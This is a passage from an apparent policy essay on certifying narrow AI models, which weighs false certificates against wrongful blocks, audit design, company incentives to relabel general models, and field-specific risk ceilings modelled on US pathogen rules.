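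Audits would find wrongful blocks much more easily than false certificates. Suppose the regulator uses a test that makes no mistakes to re-examine 50 of the 117 models that failed in the 1,000-applicant example. It will find about 42 narrow models that it should have certified. If it re-examines 100 of the 883 that passed, it has only about an 11% chance of finding the one general model. The audit would therefore probably suggest that the regulator had set the ceiling too low. But if a false certificate does 500 times as much harm as a wrongful block, the one false certificate does about five times as much harm as all 98 wrongful blocks combined. An audit that concentrated on the largest training runs would have a better chance of finding the most dangerous mistakes.

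Companies have reason to prefer thresholds that are too lenient, because a refusal can cost a company everything it spent on training, while it would pay for only a small part of the harm from a dangerous general model. Making companies liable for damage would help with moderate harms, but no company could pay for a catastrophe. Governments have a weaker incentive to be lenient. If China certifies a Chinese model, most of the profit stays in China while some of the danger goes abroad, and the same is true when the United States certifies an American model. This is another reason to require both countries' approval.

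Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators are ultimately the most legitimate people to decide how much risk is acceptable. That means deciding how to weigh harms against benefits, how far to count the cost of precautions and what to do about uncertainty. The choice reflects an ethical view, which Koessler and colleagues say people in other industries rarely state openly. A calculation like the one for 1,000 applicants adds up harms and benefits regardless of who receives them. Other principles can also apply. Koessler and colleagues give the example of American oil and gas facilities, which must meet stricter limits near schools, hospitals and prisons.

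A regulator could therefore publish the ratio it used and invite objections. Patients' groups and people worried about extinction would presumably want very different ratios, but they could at least argue about the same number, which they can't do when the regulator announces a 30% ceiling without explaining it.

### Whether different fields need different ceilings

At first, the pathogen rules imposed much the same controls on every listed agent, although some were far more dangerous than others. Morse reports that a government advisory board recommended shortening the list or dividing it by risk, because the uniform rules made legitimate research on the less harmful agents difficult. In 2010 the President ordered a separate top tier. A federal panel put 13 agents in it, including Ebola and anthrax, and laboratories that held them had to add measures such as three physical barriers and annual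 briefings on insider threats.

A similar rule for AI would set a different ceiling for each subject outside the declared field. A protein model that is unexpectedly good at programming might help to automate AI research, while one that knows an unexpected amount about medieval history is probably harmless. Suppose F/B is 1,000 for programming and 4 for history. The regulator should refuse a certificate if the chance that the model is over the limit in programming is more than about 0.1%, but could accept a 20% chance in history. It might also drop history from the test, which would reduce wrongful blocks.

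The drug calculation is a reason to vary the ceiling by declared field instead. If wrongly blocking a cancer model does ten times as much harm as wrongly blocking a model that designs perfumes, an F/B of 1,000 for the perfume model means an F/B of 100 for the cancer model. Based on the figures in the table of policies, the original ceiling is then better for cancer models and the lower ceiling is better for perfume models.

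A higher ceiling for cancer models is a reasonable idea, but it would give companies a reason to call their general models cancer models. Suppose this raises the number of general models from 20 to 100 in every 1,000 applications for cancer models. The original ceiling would then certify five general models and block 90 narrow ones, while the lower ceiling would certify one and block 360. If each false certificate counts as much as 100 wrongly blocked models, the totals are 590 and 460. The lower ceiling is again the better choice, so the higher ceiling for cancer models is no longer justified.

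The regulator could ask for evidence about the model itself instead of rewarding the label. A company could use a smaller version to show that its method finds working proteins more often than the general and specialised models biologists already have. This might be hard for a company that had simply relabelled a general model. But GPT-6.2's results suggest that the best general models could soon pass such a test too, so a company that passed would still have to show that its model was narrow.
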